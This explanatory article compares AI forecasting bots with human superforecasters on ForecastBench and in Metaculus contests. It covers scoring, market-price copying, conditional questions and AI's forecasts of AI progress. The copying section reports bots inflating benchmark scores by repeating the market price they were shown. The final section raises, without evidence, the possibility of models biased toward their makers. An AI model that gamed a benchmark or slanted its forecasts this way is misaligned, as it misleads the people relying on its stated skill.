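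Most forecasting bots use large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, inside a program that guides their research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a bot from the company Cassi AI. Its program splits a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, collects recent information and discards whatever is old or irrelevant. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

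For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked a bot from the company FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The bot gave a probability of 7% after five minutes, citing 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A bot from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The two bots' agreement may be weak evidence, because different bots often use the same language models. In a survey of bot makers after the Metaculus tournament, reported in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), the ten highest-placed outside entrants who replied had all used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.

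Bots can also practise on past events in a way that people can't. Hindustan Times explains that developers can give a bot only the information available before an event, compare its forecast with what happened, change its instructions and try again. Chess players learn from similarly rapid correction. But if the language model's training data covered the event, the bot may be reproducing the answer, so forecasts of events that haven't happened yet are better evidence of skill.

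### How ForecastBench compares people and bots

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. ForecastBench converts the Brier score, $B$, into a "Brier Index" on which higher is better:

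$$\text{Brier Index}=100\times\left(1-\sqrt{B}\right)$$

Someone who always answers 50% has an index of 50, and a perfect forecaster has an index of 100.

The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and today's bots answer entirely different questions. ForecastBench therefore adjusts scores for the difficulty of the questions. On market questions, it subtracts the error of the market price on the day forecasts were due from the forecaster's error, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who scores 0.08 where the market scored 0.10 gets −0.02, which beats the 0.01 of someone who scores 0.05 where the market scored 0.04.

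In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had probably become as accurate as the superforecasters' median forecast. If a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time for Cassi's system, about 15% for two from xAI and 14% for one from Google DeepMind. None of these gaps is statistically significant, but a test with too few questions can easily miss a real difference.

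In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) used ForecastBench's published data to calculate confidence intervals for the market questions. A negative number means that a forecaster was more accurate than the market.

| | Error relative to the market | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | −0.022 | −0.040 to −0.006 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.017 | −0.035 to −0.002 |

Cassi's system is slightly ahead, but the intervals overlap almost completely, and the superforecasters' figure is based on only 57 questions. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

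A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* thought an earlier version of the comparison was unfair to AI because it compared a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than the crowd's individual members. The objection is fair for single models, but Cassi's system also combines several forecasts.

### Good Judgment's objections

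Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in this dispute, but outsiders can check most of its objections. One is that people announce parity too early. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but three of them had fallen below by mid-April. That leaderboard also covers only dataset questions, where a bot's ability to search records helps most. The July announcement relied mainly on the full leaderboard, which includes market questions, so this objection doesn't refute it.

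But market questions may not test much more judgement. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that one asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which is a question about climate data. It also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are central to their usual method. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but Good Judgment worries that it will repeat this design. The July result shows parity only with superforecasters who worked quickly, mostly alone, and two years earlier. A broader claim would require people and bots to answer the same questions under good conditions for both.

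### Copying the market price

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's price for each market question, so a bot can score well by repeating that price. The institute examined GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, and found a correlation of 0.994 between the model's forecasts and the prices it had seen. The model gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus calculated how much the price is worth to ForecastBench's own basic models, which lack the research tools of a system like Cassi's.

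| Forecast on market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| Basic models without the price | 51.5 |
| Basic models with the price | 68.1 |
| The price they saw, unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The basic models did little better than guessing when they weren't given the market price, and when they were, their forecasts were less accurate than the price itself. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a self-published preprint, similarly finds that leading models added almost no information to the price, while superforecasters added much more.

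Dominus's main result is that 442 of 527 entries were significantly less accurate than the market price, and that none was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. This comparison is somewhat harsh because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the price forecasters saw, so even an entry that exactly copied the price it saw would have lost. But 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard also did no better than the older price.

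The superforecasters saw the prices too, and a good forecaster should use them. Dominus also acknowledges that a forecast can resemble the price without being a copy. The best evidence against copying comes from trading, because nobody can profit from a market by agreeing with its price. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch used $100,000 to bet where its bot disagreed with a prediction market, and had gained 6% since June. One of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. People hear more about traders who win than about those who lose, so these results don't show what a typical bot could earn. Copying probably explains many mediocre scores on ForecastBench but not the best ones.

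### Bots against people on the same questions

Bots and people answer the same questions in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest. In July 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. A bot won it on 5 September, and others came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot.

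The Cup usually has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. Preseen's bot came third in the spring, but the company didn't make the top five in the summer. The scoring also rewards entrants for how long their forecasts stay close to the truth, which favours bots that can answer at once and update constantly. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, calls such results "more like exhibition results" than those of strict contests.

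Metaculus runs a more careful test. It selects ten "Pros", people with excellent records on the site, to answer some of the questions in its bot tournament, and hides their forecasts from the bots. It then compares the Pros' combined forecast with that of the ten bots that did best on the other questions. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

$$100\times\ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}\right)$$

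where each $p$ is the probability that a team gave to the correct answer. The last column of the table shows what each average score would mean if the Pros had given the correct answer 60%.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
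| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 60% |

The Pros won every time, but their leads in 2026 were not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the spring score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, or 57% to 61% in the last column. This interval rules out a large gap on questions like these, so it is better evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench's July result.

The Pros' advantage is clearer when they compete as individuals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they took six of the top ten places in the summer, including the top four, compared with nine of the top ten in the spring. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment writes in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that Metaculus Pros are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, who work in teams and qualify separately.

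### Questions that begin with "if"

Governments often want to know what would happen if they adopted a policy. Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten in November 2026 that AI systems had done significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers he spoke to thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but expected gradual improvement.

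Even a perfect answer to a conditional question can mislead someone who wants to know about causes. Suppose there is an even chance that the economy is already weak. A weak economy gives the opposition an 80% chance of winning the next election and leads to a recession 60% of the time, whoever wins. In a strong economy, both figures are 20%. Then

$$P(\text{recession}\mid\text{opposition wins})=\frac{0.5\times0.8\times0.6+0.5\times0.2\times0.2}{0.5}=52\%$$

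The same calculation gives 28% if the opposition loses. An accurate forecaster would therefore report a gap of 24 percentage points, even though the election has no effect on the economy. Forecasts about AI regulation could mislead in the same way, since governments may be more likely to regulate when AI already looks dangerous.

A bot could estimate the probabilities separately for many combinations of circumstances, which would take people far too long. The institute is testing this in Freeciv, a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Success would be encouraging, though the real world is harder to forecast than a game.

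### Forecasts many years ahead

ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years away, but most of its resolved questions have short horizons. Competent bots haven't existed long enough to have a long-range record. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge when forecasting years ahead.

Alexander describes an ideal experiment in which researchers would remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and ask it to forecast what came next. A language model trained only on old text could take such a test today. But it would have much less training data than current models do, so a poor result might be weak evidence of how well current models can forecast.

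### AI forecasts of AI progress

A strong record on elections and oil prices doesn't show that a bot can predict AI progress. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI claimed a solution in September. If it holds up, the evidence will favour, by 4 to 1, someone who had said 20% over those who said 5%.

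Some researchers told Alexander that this may not be a special weakness, because AI's abilities tend to improve together and several years of underestimates may amount to one large error. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from past frequencies and adjusting slightly works badly for AI. Metaculus recommends that caution in the standard prompt for its own bots, telling them that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". Bots that follow this advice may be slow to expect advances in AI, as the superforecasters were in 2022.

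Forecasts of AI's forecasting ability seem to have been too cautious. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, and the median specialist said 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, had extended the trend and projected parity in November 2026. AI probably reached parity in July 2026. Parity is slightly easier than beating the score, but the trend projection still looks more accurate than either group's median forecast.

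A bot's caution is also hard to correct. Alexander asked researchers at the institute about telling a bot to assume that AI will advance quickly. They said the bot just raises its probabilities on all AI questions without working out what follows from the assumption.

Researchers have begun to collect AI systems' forecasts of AI progress so that the forecasts can be scored later. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) asked leading models to predict benchmark scores after April 2026. Their forecasts for two science and general-knowledge tests clustered near the maximum score, which takes little skill to predict if AI systems already do well on those tests. The models disagreed more about Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, so its results should be more useful for identifying which models forecast well.

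Users may also reject a bot's forecast when it matters most to them. Alexander asked two bots for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with checks on data centres, and they gave 1% and 2.2%. His community had recently put much of its money and effort into pursuing such a treaty. He decided the question was beyond the bots' proven abilities, but admitted it was "a bad look" to dismiss them the first time their forecasts seriously conflicted with his views.

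Alexander suggests that people may suspect a machine of bias less than they would a person, but they have reason to be suspicious when a machine forecasts the future of AI. A company that trains a language model may gain or lose money depending on what people expect of AI, and its training choices could tilt the model's forecasts even if nobody intends it. This doesn't show that any company has tilted its model's forecasts. Asking models from several companies about one another's future systems, and scoring the answers, could reveal whether each model's forecasts are too favorable to its own maker. The test would be imperfect because a company can influence some of the outcomes by choosing when to release a system or publish its scores.
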